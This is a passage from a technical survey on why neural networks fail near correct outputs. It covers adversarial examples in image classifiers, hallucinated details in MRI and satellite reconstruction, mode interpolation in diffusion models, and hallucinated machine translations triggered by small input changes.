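The participation ratio is weak evidence about volume, because the samples start as noise and barely move in a standard network. Uniform noise spreads equally in all directions, so with $N$ samples its participation ratio is about $D/(1 + D/N)$, which is 3,063 for a million samples in 3,072 dimensions. The starting points alone would therefore give almost exactly the reported 3,060.

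This estimate can mislead. Suppose the network were confident of "cat" only on an extremely thin sheet, where the first colour value is almost exactly 0.5. Gradient ascent would move each noise picture onto the sheet by changing that one value. The samples would have a participation ratio of about 3,070 and lie very close to their starting points, but the sheet's volume would be nearly zero. Many tiny pockets scattered near every noise picture would give a similar result, so the estimate doesn't show whether the samples lie in one vast region or in pockets like those described in 2013. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate has the same weakness, because it uses distances between samples that are still very close to the noise pictures.

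The regions' volumes are also limited, because no input can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once. The ten regions therefore can't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the average is at most 0.1%, despite the enormous dimension estimates.

An old experiment shows more directly that a region can have little volume and still be close to many points outside it. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 pictures of Gaussian noise to a CIFAR-10 network. It assigned 93.4% of them to some class with a probability above 0.5, but never to "truck". With 95% confidence, "truck" covers less than about 0.3% of such noise. Yet a single gradient step from a noise picture reached "truck" every time.

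Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, explain how every class can be nearby without assuming anything about volume. Twenty planes can cut a high-dimensional space into more than a million cells. If the space has more than about 250 dimensions, changing two coordinates is typically enough to get from any cell to any other, because there are so many pairs of coordinates. In an experiment with handwritten digits, changing the same 11 of 784 pixels could turn the network's answer into any other digit. These changes may be very large, so the result doesn't carry over to faint changes of every pixel.

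Salvatore and colleagues recognise that dimension alone doesn't determine distance, and they use a model in which the confident region is an ellipsoid. If it has dimension $d$ and typical radius $R$, the expected squared distance from a random picture is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6} - R\right\}^2.$$

With radii between 6 and 30, chosen to match a volume estimate, the squared distance drops from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ grows. This result depends on the assumed radius, since a ball of radius 1 with the full 3,072 dimensions would still be at a squared distance of 468.

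The correlation across the 18 networks is real, but robustness may be the cause of the lower participation ratio rather than its result. Robust training makes the output less sensitive to small changes, so gradient ascent has to move further to reach a probability of 0.9. Samples that have moved further resemble noise less and have a lower participation ratio. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically assign a probability of only 0.6–0.7 to test pictures they classify correctly.

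*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found the opposite trend with a different estimate. The study took random flat slices through a training picture and searched each one for inputs of a chosen class. The fewer dimensions a slice needs before the search succeeds, the higher the estimated dimension of the class region. On CIFAR-10 the estimates also exceeded 3,000, but networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and other corruptions. The two studies tested different kinds of robustness, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a high dimension can't be a general sign of fragility. This estimate doesn't measure volume either, since it depends on how wide the region looks from the starting picture, and a small region nearby can look as wide as a large one far away.

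### Errors on and off the data manifold

Natural pictures seem to lie near a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all pictures. Nobody can describe this surface exactly for photographs, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, created pictures for which they knew it exactly. Each picture shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a list of 1,200 numbers into the curve, computes the correct label and draws a picture of 60 × 60 pixels. Every picture the program can draw is on the manifold.

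A standard image classifier trained on 66 million such pictures reached 98.75% accuracy. Kindermans and Staats then attacked it in two ways. One attack changed the pixels directly by a Euclidean distance of 0.15, a change too faint to see easily. The other changed the 1,200 numbers, redrew the curve and recomputed the correct label, so the altered picture stayed on the manifold.

| Network and attack | Accuracy |
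|---|---|
| Standard training, no attack | 98.75% |
| Standard training, pixel attack | 12.86% |
| Standard training, strongest attack on the manifold | 94.8% |
| Training with random pixel noise, pixel attack | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the manifold cut the error rate from 87% to 5%. The remaining errors were also more understandable, because they tended to involve curves that barely crossed themselves or narrowly avoided it. Pixel attacks on the standard network worked on both easy and difficult curves.

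The last row comes from a network trained on noisy pictures, which effectively thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked pictures. This removed about 92% of the errors. It doesn't prove that leaving the manifold caused the errors, because noise can also make the network less sensitive in general. Kindermans and Staats note that the same defence works much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks can also fail on the manifold, since the successful attack in the two-spheres experiment never left the spheres.

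### Which inputs a guarantee has to cover

The curve pictures form a surface of at most 1,200 dimensions in a space of 3,600, so their volume is zero. A network could be right on every one of them and still fail on inputs a very small distance away. Those failures wouldn't count toward any error measure weighted by the data distribution, including the largest error over all inputs that the distribution can produce. Raising $p$ in the L^p error wouldn't help, because failures with zero probability contribute nothing to it at any $p$.

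Extending the domain to every possible picture creates a different problem, because random static has no correct label. One could require the network to reject static, as Goodfellow and colleagues did by counting every confident label for noise as an error. By that standard, the network fails on most of the space. They also trained a network to reject Gaussian noise without error, but changing the noise by one gradient step made the network confident again.

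Robust accuracy is measured on a domain between these extremes, which contains real pictures and everything within a stated distance of them. People can label these images correctly. Random changes as small as an attack's rarely cause errors, so the failures fill only a small share of the volume around a typical picture, though they can extend far in some directions.

The claim that failure regions are small therefore holds up best when "small" means low probability. When it means low volume, the claim is plausible near real pictures, but it is false for the whole cube of possible images if confident labels for static count as errors. When it means small diameter, the claim fits poorly with the long stretches of wrong labels and with transfer between networks, although some failures may be isolated and specific to one network.

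The number of samples needed for a guarantee also depends on the domain. The earlier count of $10^{2147}$ samples for slowly changing functions was for all possible CIFAR-10 pictures. If natural pictures formed a flat 20-dimensional cube, the count would be about 95 trillion, but the guarantee would cover only the pictures in that cube.

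## Why do image reconstruction and image generation models invent details?

A slightly altered photograph of a cat still contains everything needed to label it correctly, but a medical scan may not contain enough information to determine the image doctors want to see. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for example, hospitals can shorten a scan by skipping some measurements, and a network then fills in the missing information using what it learned from earlier scans. If it fills in a detail wrongly, the result can look just like real anatomy.

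Image generators also produce false details, such as hands with six fingers. Skipped measurements can't be the reason, because a generated image doesn't have to match a particular patient or scene.

### Images with the same measurement

A forward model describes how an image $x$, written as a list of pixel values, produces a measurement $y$. For many scanners it is approximately linear:

$$y = Hx + e,$$

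where $H$ is a known matrix and $e$ is noise. The null space of $H$ contains every image $n$ with $Hn = 0$. Adding such an $n$ to the true image changes the picture but not the measurement. Suppose a toy scanner records only the sum of two pixels. The images (3, 5) and (4, 4) both give 8, and their difference, (1, −1), is in the null space.

Suppose two possible true images $x$ and $x'$ give the same measurement $y$. A reconstruction method sees only $y$, so it returns the same image $z$ in both cases. By the triangle inequality,

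$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - z\| + \|z - x'\|,$$

so at least one of the two errors is at least half the distance between $x$ and $x'$. This holds for every method, however large the network or its training set.

Now suppose one patient in a thousand has a lesion that lies in the null space, and all patients are otherwise identical. Let the distance between the healthy image and the image with the lesion be 1. A method could respond to the shared measurement in several ways:

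| Returned image | Average error | Error for a healthy patient | Error for a patient with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always healthy | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| Lesion at 0.1% of its real contrast | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Lesion at half its real contrast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lesion at random in one scan per thousand | 0.002 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

Always returning the healthy image has the lowest average error but fails completely on the patient with the lesion. A test on 1,000 random patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with the lesion, in which case this method would get a perfect score. Training on squared error produces the second row, where the lesion is far too faint to see. The third row has the smallest possible uniform error, but it puts a half-strength lesion in every scan, which is useless to a doctor.

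The same mechanism can make a model invent lesions. If the training scans came from a specialist clinic where 60% of patients have a certain lesion, the model would get the lowest average error by always showing it, so every healthy patient would appear to have it.

These errors differ from the missed spikes in the sample-complexity proofs, where a correct function $u$ exists and enough samples would determine it. Here one measurement has two correct outputs, so no such function exists and more samples would not help. A million training pairs would contain about 1,000 patients with the lesion, all with the same measurement as the other 999,000.

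### Hallucination maps

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) proposed hallucination maps to separate details that a reconstruction method filled in from errors with other causes, such as noise or an inaccurate forward model. An ordinary error map shows only the difference between the reconstruction and the true image at each pixel, whatever its cause.

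Bhadra and colleagues split every image into patterns, using the singular value decomposition of $H$, the matrix that models the scanner. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures how strongly the scanner responds to it. Recovering a pattern means dividing by that value, so if the scanner responds at 1% strength, the division multiplies the noise by 100. They therefore set a threshold and count every pattern with a smaller singular value as part of a "generalized" null space. The rest of the image can be recovered stably from the data alone.

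One map compares the null-space part of the reconstruction with that of the true image. The data hardly constrain this part, so errors there come mainly from the method's assumptions about what images look like. A second map shows whether the remaining part agrees with a stable inversion of the data. The null-space map requires the true image, so researchers can use it to compare methods on test data, but doctors can't use it to spot errors in an individual scan.

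### Accuracy on one image can cause an error on another

Better accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent hallucinations. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) proved that a method that performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from that image to another. For example, if a cyst is invisible in the measurement, a network that perfectly reconstructs the brain with the cyst also adds the cyst to the healthy brain, because both brains give the same measurement.

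Now suppose the cyst is almost invisible, so that the images with and without it are 1 apart but their measurements differ by only 0.001. A method with an error of at most 0.1 on both images must return outputs at least 0.8 apart. It therefore amplifies the change in the measurements at least 800-fold, and a little noise could make a cyst appear or disappear. The peer-reviewed version of *The Troublesome Kernel* states the general result that methods that perform too well on two or more images can hallucinate or be unstable. Avoiding hallucinations can thus produce the same sensitivity to small changes that makes classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples. The paper also proves that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, aren't rare, and that standard training may encourage them.

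In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) turned the transfer of details into a necessary and sufficient condition. They assume a set of realistic images and noise of length below $\epsilon$. The feasible set of a measurement contains every realistic image that could have produced that measurement. A method is consistent if measuring its output would reproduce the original measurement to within the noise.

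They say that a method hallucinates a detail $d$ on a true image $x$ if $x + d$ is realistic and the method's output is close to $x + d$ instead of $x$. They prove that a consistent method with realistic outputs does this exactly when it is sufficiently accurate on $x + d$. The same measurement could have come from either image, so an accurate reconstruction of $x + d$ is a hallucination if the true image is $x$. One can therefore test for hallucinations without knowing the true image, as long as one can find a realistic image without the detail. The detail must also barely affect the measurement, changing it by at most $2\epsilon$.

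The size of these errors depends on the worst-case kernel size $K$, the largest distance between two realistic images that could have produced the same measurement. Every method has a worst-case error of at least $K/2$, and a method whose outputs are realistic and consistent with the measurement has a worst-case error of at most $K$. Better training can therefore reduce the worst-case error of such a method by at most a factor of two. Any larger improvement requires better measurements or a narrower set of possible images.

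A blurry average of the possible images avoids hallucinations in this sense, but it may not look realistic. Adding noise during training, a common way to make networks more stable, doesn't solve the problem either. Iagaru and colleagues show that a method whose output changes too little in response to noise must hallucinate details nearly half the size of the feasible set.

### Experiments with digits, brains and satellite pictures

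To test the role of missing information, Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to recover 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits from blurred 12 × 12 versions. Without noise, no two digits in the dataset had identical blurred versions, and the network reconstructed the first 100 test digits almost perfectly. But the closest blurred digits were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of size 0.3 or 0.6 was enough to hide some of these differences. Networks trained with this noise produced hallucinations, and they produced more at the higher noise level.

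The training set contained no 1s, 3s or 4s, and the noisier network turned a 4 into a 9. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain this mistake, because the noise-free network hadn't seen 1s, 3s or 4s either and reconstructed them accurately. However, the experimenters counted hallucinations by eye, and some cases were ambiguous.

The MRI experiment used more than 16,500 brain images and simulated scans eight times faster than normal. A detail was cut out of one image, the part of it that the scanner could measure was removed, and the rest was pasted into another image. The altered image had almost the same measurement as the unaltered one. This worked for blood vessels and for a cyst near the pineal gland, which still looked realistic after the change. A U-Net, a standard network for reconstructing images, gave nearly the same output for both measurements and left out the pasted detail. If the altered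 image showed a real patient's brain, the U-Net would have missed the cyst. A larger mass changed the measurement so much that removing the measurable part visibly distorted it, so this method did not produce a clear example of a missed tumour.

In a larger test, they replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 images and kept 1,686 of the resulting pairs. The larger of the U-Net's two errors on each pair was usually above the theoretical minimum, which is half the distance between the images, but of the same order of magnitude. They discarded pairs for which the network's two outputs differed too much, which biases the result somewhat in the theory's favour. They also found no pair of unaltered brain images with measurements similar enough for the network to confuse the two. The experiment therefore shows that the scanner can miss realistic details, but not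 how often this happens to patients.

Iagaru and colleagues also cite a clinical comparison of a commercial reconstruction method, Deep Resolve Boost, with standard MRI. Image quality was the same or better in 95.7% of the accelerated scan sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts. Not every artefact is a hallucination, so 84.8% isn't a hallucination rate. In two patients, though, artefacts in the temporal lobes resembled disease, and other scans confirmed there was no lesion. The comparison shows that images can look better overall while containing misleading details.

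A blurry satellite picture may not show whether a building is in good condition. Iagaru and colleagues studied a diffusion model that sharpens satellite pictures from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. They found pairs of sharp pictures that differed in whether the buildings were in good condition but had almost the same blurred version. On small patches, the model's error was often close to the theoretical minimum. Reaching this minimum requires an output halfway between the possible pictures, so the model was apparently returning a compromise instead of one of the sharp pictures.

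### Large errors hidden by a good average

Hallucination levels also vary between networks that receive the same measurements. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, measured this with a definition that doesn't use the null space. They describe an image by its wavelet coefficients, which record how much detail it contains at each position and scale. Around each predicted coefficient they place an interval of radius $R_j$. They use conformal prediction, a statistical calibration method, to choose the radius so that the true coefficient falls inside with a probability of at least 99%. CHEM measures how far the true coefficients $c_j$ fall outside the intervals around the predictions $\hat c_j$:

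$$\text{CHEM} = \text{average over } j \text{ of } \ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ |\hat c_j - c_j| - R_j)\big].$$

In practice they also cap the contribution of each coefficient.

Suppose all the radii are 0.1. One model is wrong by 0.1 on each of 100 coefficients, and another is wrong by 1 on a single coefficient. Both have a total squared error of 1, but the first model's errors add nothing to CHEM, while the second's add 0.9. Still, Li and colleagues prove bounds on CHEM in terms of the mean absolute error of the coefficients, which for standard wavelets is at most the square root of the mean squared error. A model with a very small mean squared error therefore can't have a large CHEM.

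CHEM is closer to a measure of rare large errors than to what most people mean by hallucination. It counts missing and invented details alike. Its intervals are calibrated for each model, so a network that is wrong by the same large amount on every picture would get very wide intervals and a CHEM of about zero. Because CHEM is an average, the one missed lesion in a thousand would add very little to it.

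Li and colleagues compared three networks that sharpen blurred pictures of galaxies. Two of them were a U-Net with 7.8 million parameters and Learnlets, which had 21,673. Their mean squared errors were similar, but Learnlets had a much lower CHEM. As training continued, the U-Net's training loss kept falling, but its CHEM eventually began to rise. On ordinary photographs, a diffusion method called DPS had a lower mean squared error than RAM, a general-purpose reconstruction network, but a higher CHEM.

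Missing information can't explain these differences, because the competing networks received the same blurred pictures. Li and colleagues look for an explanation in approximation theory. They prove that the worst error of U-shaped networks has a lower bound that shrinks very slowly as the network grows. The bound falls roughly like $K^{-2/t}$, where $K$ is the number of parameters and $t$ the number of pixels. For a 32 × 32-pixel picture, using ten times as many parameters lowers the bound by less than half a percent. However, the bound concerns the hardest of a wide range of inputs and applies to U-shaped networks in general, so it doesn't explain why Learnlets did better than the U-Net.

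CHEM and the null-space map of Bhadra and colleagues often highlight different places. Li and colleagues compared the highest-ranked 1% of pixels in each map for a galaxy picture. Of the pixels in at least one set, only 3–5% were in both. This is about 6 to 11 times the overlap expected by chance, but a hallucination rate clearly depends on the definition used.

### How a diffusion model can land between real images

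A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time. In training, a program adds noise to real images in many small steps, and the network learns to predict the noise. If the model gets no prompt, no particular output is correct. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a hallucination as an output that has zero or negligible probability under the true distribution of images.

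The pointwise error can still be defined for what the network learns. At each noise level, the predicted noise is proportional to an estimate of the score function,

$$s(x) = \nabla \log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the density of the noisy images. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so following it leads from noise towards likely images.

In one dimension, suppose half the data cluster around −5 and half around 5, each following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The score is then

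$$s(x) = -x + 5\tanh(5x).$$

It rises steeply near the midpoint, from −4.4 at $x = -0.46$ to 4.4 at $x = 0.46$. It pushes samples on each side of the midpoint towards the cluster on that side.

The density at the midpoint is $2e^{-12.5}$ times the peak density, or about 7 millionths. The whole steep strip has a probability of about 3 in a million, so a training set of 50,000 points most likely has none there. A network that returned a score of zero throughout the strip would have a uniform error of 4.4, but this would add less than 0.00006 to its mean squared error, compared with a mean squared score of about 1. Squared-error training therefore hardly penalises the network for getting the score wrong there.

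This matters because samples can pass through the strip during generation. While the noise is still high, the two clusters overlap and samples often lie near the middle. As the noise is removed, the score has to push them to one side. If the score has only a quarter of the correct slope, a sample close to the midpoint takes about four times as long to move away, and may still be near it when generation ends.

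### Experiments with the true score

Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three narrow clusters centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and generated 100 million samples from it. Some samples fell between neighbouring clusters, although the true density halfway between them is only about $4 \times 10^{-22}$ of its peak. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, because a mode is a peak of a distribution. It became rarer when they used more training data, used more generation steps, or moved one cluster further away. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the interpolated samples fell between nearest neighbours but not along the diagonals.

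The learned score was smoother than the true one between the clusters. In a control experiment, samples generated with the true score in place of the network showed no mode interpolation. This is strong evidence that the learned score causes mode interpolation in these examples. It doesn't show that the smoothness between clusters is responsible, because using the true score also removed any errors elsewhere.

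Someone who knew that the data came from three normal distributions could calculate a nearly exact score by fitting those distributions to the same 50,000 training points.

The evidence is weaker for pictures. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images that could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, each at most once. About 5% of the images it generated contained the same shape twice. They looked for interpolation in the network's internal representation, because a picture with two squares isn't a pixel-by-pixel blend of two valid pictures. In a two-dimensional projection of that representation, the images with two squares lay between two groups of images with one. Such projections can distort distances, so this is suggestive at best. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands also produced extra and missing fingers, but they couldn't repeat the control because the true score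 for hands is unknown.

Hallucinations are also harder to define for pictures. As *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out, not every interpolation is a hallucination, and people sometimes want a model to combine attributes that never appeared together in training. The training images alone don't show whether a new combination is forbidden or merely absent, though for the drawings, the program's rules do.

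Aithal and colleagues also calculated the model's prediction of the final image at each step. These predictions kept changing late in the process for hallucinated samples but settled down for others. Discarding samples with unstable predictions removed 95% of the hallucinated drawings and kept 95% of the valid ones. For hands, the figures were about 80% and 81%.

### Making the score steeper

If an overly smooth score is the cause, sharpening it should help. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, do this during generation, without further training. In one dimension, they replace the learned score $s$ with

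$$s(x) - \alpha\, s''(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Just to the right of the midpoint in the two-cluster example, the score bends downwards and $s''$ is negative, so the correction makes the push to the right stronger. On the left it strengthens the push to the left. Among 100,000 generated samples, the number between clusters fell from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two.

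For the drawings of shapes, the correction reduced the share of hallucinated images from 6.0% to 2.1% but raised the share of blank images from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good images stayed at 92%. The correction moved samples away from invalid pictures but did not reliably move them to valid ones.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, change the training instead. They penalize a score that changes too gradually, and weight this penalty more heavily in the last, least noisy steps. Calculating the slope of the score for a whole image would take too much computation, so they estimate it from the network's predicted uncertainty for each pixel. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated images without and with the penalty. Latent models generate a compressed version of the image, and pixel models generate the image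 directly.

| Images | Pixel model | With penalty | Latent model | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Chessboards | 71.0 | 56.0 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The penalty helped in every case, but the size of the benefit is less certain because both the improvements and the baselines vary a lot. For hands, the baseline is 23.3% in one comparison and 11.0% in another from the same paper. For shapes, Bhosale and colleagues report a baseline of 29.5%, compared with 5–6% in the other two studies, partly because they also count shapes in the wrong place.

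Bhosale and colleagues also tested the cause by deliberately making the score smoother. Stronger penalties on large weights and smaller training sets both led to smoother scores and more samples between clusters. Their theorem gives less support than these experiments. It proves a minimum for the density outside the real data, and this minimum is lower for a steeper score, but the actual density doesn't have to fall with it.

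A correction can also make the outputs less varied. *Dynamic Guidance* adjusts the generation process step by step, using a classifier to choose which kind of image to steer towards. Bhosale and colleagues compare its reported ImageNet results with those of their own method. *Dynamic Guidance* had higher precision (0.75 against 0.68), meaning that a larger share of its images resembled real ones, but lower recall (0.23 against 0.51), meaning that its images covered a smaller share of the real ones. A generator could avoid most hallucinations by making only a few safe pictures.

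### Which errors could better training remove?

Using the true score as a control separates the two causes, because it shows whether the error would remain if the network had learned the distribution of images perfectly. The error disappeared in the experiments with clusters, but it would remain in the lesion example. If one patient in a thousand with this measurement has the lesion, a perfect diffusion model for reconstruction would draw it in one scan per thousand, chosen at random. It would therefore miss 99.9% of the real lesions, and nearly all the lesions it drew would be false.

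Both kinds of error can be large while the average error is small, as Berner and colleagues suggested for hallucinations in tomographic images. More samples or a better training method might correct a score between two clusters, but detecting a lesion that does not affect the measurement requires a longer or different scan.

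## Do invented statements and translations by language models fit the same account?

Translation is the better place to look for large errors right next to correct outputs, because a German sentence contains nearly everything needed to translate it into English. A question about a stranger's birthday doesn't contain the date, so a language model can answer it reliably only if the date was in its training text. Inventing a fact may have more in common with missing a lesion that doesn't show up on a scan.

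### One inserted word

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source, and found them with a simple search. They took a sentence that the system translated acceptably, inserted one token (a word or piece of a word), and translated it again. They compared translations with an adjusted version of BLEU, a score based on shared words and short phrases. The first translation had to score above 0.09 against a human one. The second counted as a hallucination if it scored below 0.01 against the first translation, which means that the two had almost no words in common.

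A blog summary of the work, *Hallucination*, reports that the search succeeded on 73% of sentences in a German–English test set when the system always chose the most likely next word, and on 48% when it compared several candidate translations. That system used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models. A small transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time.

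A high rate of this kind can arise even if a typical inserted word causes no failure. The search drew on more than 300 tokens and four positions, which gives about 1,200 variants of each sentence. If one failure among them is enough and the variants fail independently, a failure rate of 0.11% per variant would make the search succeed for 73% of sentences. This would resemble the situation with image classifiers, where most pictures have an error nearby but random changes seldom hit it.

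But the failures aren't spread evenly over sentences. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, linked them to memorised training examples. They trained ten transformers, each on about 101,000 of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. For each sentence, they compared the translations by models trained on it with those by the other models. A large difference in quality means the models had memorised the sentence. They then put each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones, and repeated the comparison with three measures of quality.

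| Measure used to find memorised sentences | Memorised sentences with a hallucination | Random sentences with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character sequences (chrF) | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Exact match with the human translation | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

With the first measure, the memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations in at most 3,000 insertions, a rate of at least 14%, while the random sentences produced one hallucination.

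Raunak and colleagues explain this with a theory by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. When many kinds of example are rare, a network can improve its accuracy by memorising a single representative of each kind. A sentence counts as memorised if models that had not trained on it translated it much worse. Such a sentence is therefore probably a small region of good output in a part of the input space where the system does badly. This is the reverse of the bad cube, a small region of error in accurate surroundings. The average error can be low in both cases, because rare sentences have little weight in the average.

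The detection rule could also produce false alarms. If a training pair is mismatched, with a German sentence next to an unrelated English one, a network can reproduce the English only by memorising it. When an extra word is added to the German sentence, the network might translate it correctly, and the rule would count the correct translation as a hallucination.

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases on a larger scale. They drew 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of an English–Chinese transformer and changed the English by deleting each character with a probability of 10%, capitalising each word with a probability of 10%, or putting a random token at the beginning. They counted a case if the original translation scored above 0.3 BLEU against the human one, and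 the new translation scored below 0.03 against the original and was not a copy of the source.

This yielded 623 hallucinations from misspellings, 270 from capital letters and 1,307 from inserted tokens. These counts don't show how often hallucinations occur, because the study kept only sentences of a certain length and quality. In one case, a few missing letters in a passage about Republicans living abroad turned its translation into a notice about who may delete comments on a website.

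Xu and colleagues traced how much each word contributed to invented translations and found that the source as a whole mattered slightly more than in normal translations. However, the same few source words dominated at nearly every step, whereas in a normal translation the system draws on different words as it moves through the sentence.

This fits the triangle-inequality argument for adversarial examples. A few typing errors hardly change the correct translation but change the system's output completely. Because the original translation was at least acceptable, the new one must normally be badly wrong.

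### Do larger models still do this?

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested much larger systems with similar changes, translating from English into 31 languages. M2M is a family of dedicated translation models, and ChatGPT refers to the March 2023 version. A translation again counted as a hallucination only if the original translation was acceptable and the new one was almost unrelated. The table shows the average percentage of hallucinations, grouped by how much training text exists for the language.

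| Model | Little text | Medium | Much text |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 0.261 | 0.140 | 0 |
| M2M, 12 billion parameters | 0.296 | 0.017 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0 |

These rates are far below those of 2018, but the tests differ. Guerreiro and colleagues didn't search through hundreds of insertions for each sentence, and they kept only the 20% of eligible sentences that the models translated best on average. This selection probably had little effect on the rates, because they found almost no correlation between the quality of the original translation and the risk of a hallucination.

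Most of ChatGPT's hallucinations disappeared when the researchers sampled another translation of the same input. So if the pointwise error is the probability of a wrong output, it was moderate at these inputs, and the first sample was partly bad luck. Some outputs were refusals to translate or text in the wrong language, which are different failures from a fluent, unrelated sentence.

Further training can help as well. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) compared the language model LLaMA with Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions. Alpaca hallucinated less often than LLaMA when translating slightly altered English sentences into Czech and Ukrainian. Combining several candidate translations lowered the rate further.

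More recent work mostly tests the effect of typos in questions and other prompts. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered 82.1% of the questions in a broad knowledge test correctly. Accuracy fell to 74.9% with a typo in 5% of the words, and only about six points further, to 68.8%, with a typo in 75% of them. This looks more like a general loss of accuracy than a few isolated failures, and a wrong answer in such a test is not necessarily an invented one.

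*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) names implicit denoising, in which the model recovers the intended words internally, as a key factor in how models cope with such badly damaged text. It does not establish which components do the denoising.

A change that looks small to a reader may be large for the model. Language models process text as tokens, and a typo can split one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore separates typing errors from inserted fillers such as "um", which leave the original prompt's tokens intact. In pictures, the distance between colour values measures the size of a change for both the attacker and the network. Text has no standard measure like this, so it's harder to say how close a failure is to a correct output.

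### Whole domains and whole languages

Many bad translations occur without any change to the input. Raunak and colleagues deliberately caused some by adding mismatched sentence pairs to the training data. In one version, they repeated each of 21 German sentences 1,000 times, pairing it with a different, unrelated English sentence each time. The system then tended to produce repetitive nonsense for those 21 sentences, yet according to *Hallucination*, its score on the ordinary test set hardly changed. In this case, wrong training data for specific inputs caused severe local errors that the low average error hid.

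The failures on unfamiliar text that Berner and colleagues cite are much broader. Müller and colleagues trained a German–English system on medical text only and tested it on software manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. It translated an instruction to be subtle as a sentence about drug levels in patients with kidney disease. In a blind check of 100 sentences per domain, 35% of the translations from the unfamiliar domains were hallucinations, compared with 2% for medical text. In the same check, 2% of the human translations were also classed as hallucinations, so the medical rate was no higher than the noise in the judgments.

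The neural system translated 84% of the text from unfamiliar domains inadequately. An older statistical system trained on the same data also did badly, with 57% inadequate translations, but only 4% were hallucinations. Most of its bad translations were not fluent, so readers could spot them more easily than the neural system's errors.

The 84% error rate is an average, and any test on subtitles or laws would reveal it immediately. Training on all five kinds of text raised the average BLEU score on the other four domains from 11.7 to 35.4.

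Guerreiro and colleagues found that broad training data can remove the effect of the domain. The models they tested, trained on billions of sentence pairs from the web, did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text than on Wikipedia. The amount of training text in each language mattered far more. The 12-billion-parameter M2M model hallucinated on an average of 11.2% of unaltered sentences when it translated between English and languages with little training text, and on none for the languages with the most. The median for the first group was 2.2%, so a few languages account for most of the average.

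Newer language models have the same weakness. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), every model tested translated Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, poorly. For conversations about medicine, the entire output was often invented. The models fail on typical inputs in these languages, so the uniform error adds little information beyond the average error.

Where hallucinations are less common, the sentences that lead to them vary with the target language. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) identified 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese. For each of the other target languages, only 5 to 19 of these sentences also led to hallucinations. The English sentences are therefore not difficult in themselves. With image classifiers, by contrast, an adversarial example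 for one network often fools another. The comparison is loose, because here the task changes as well as the model.

Errors may also be getting harder to count. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) notes that language models often add invented material to translations that are otherwise connected to the source. A rule that looks for two translations with almost no words in common would miss these cases.

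### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Some researchers have argued that hallucinated statements of fact are mathematically unavoidable. Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for any language model a computer can run, the correct answers can be defined so that the model hallucinates on infinitely many prompts. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a slightly stronger version, in which the same definition works for all such models.

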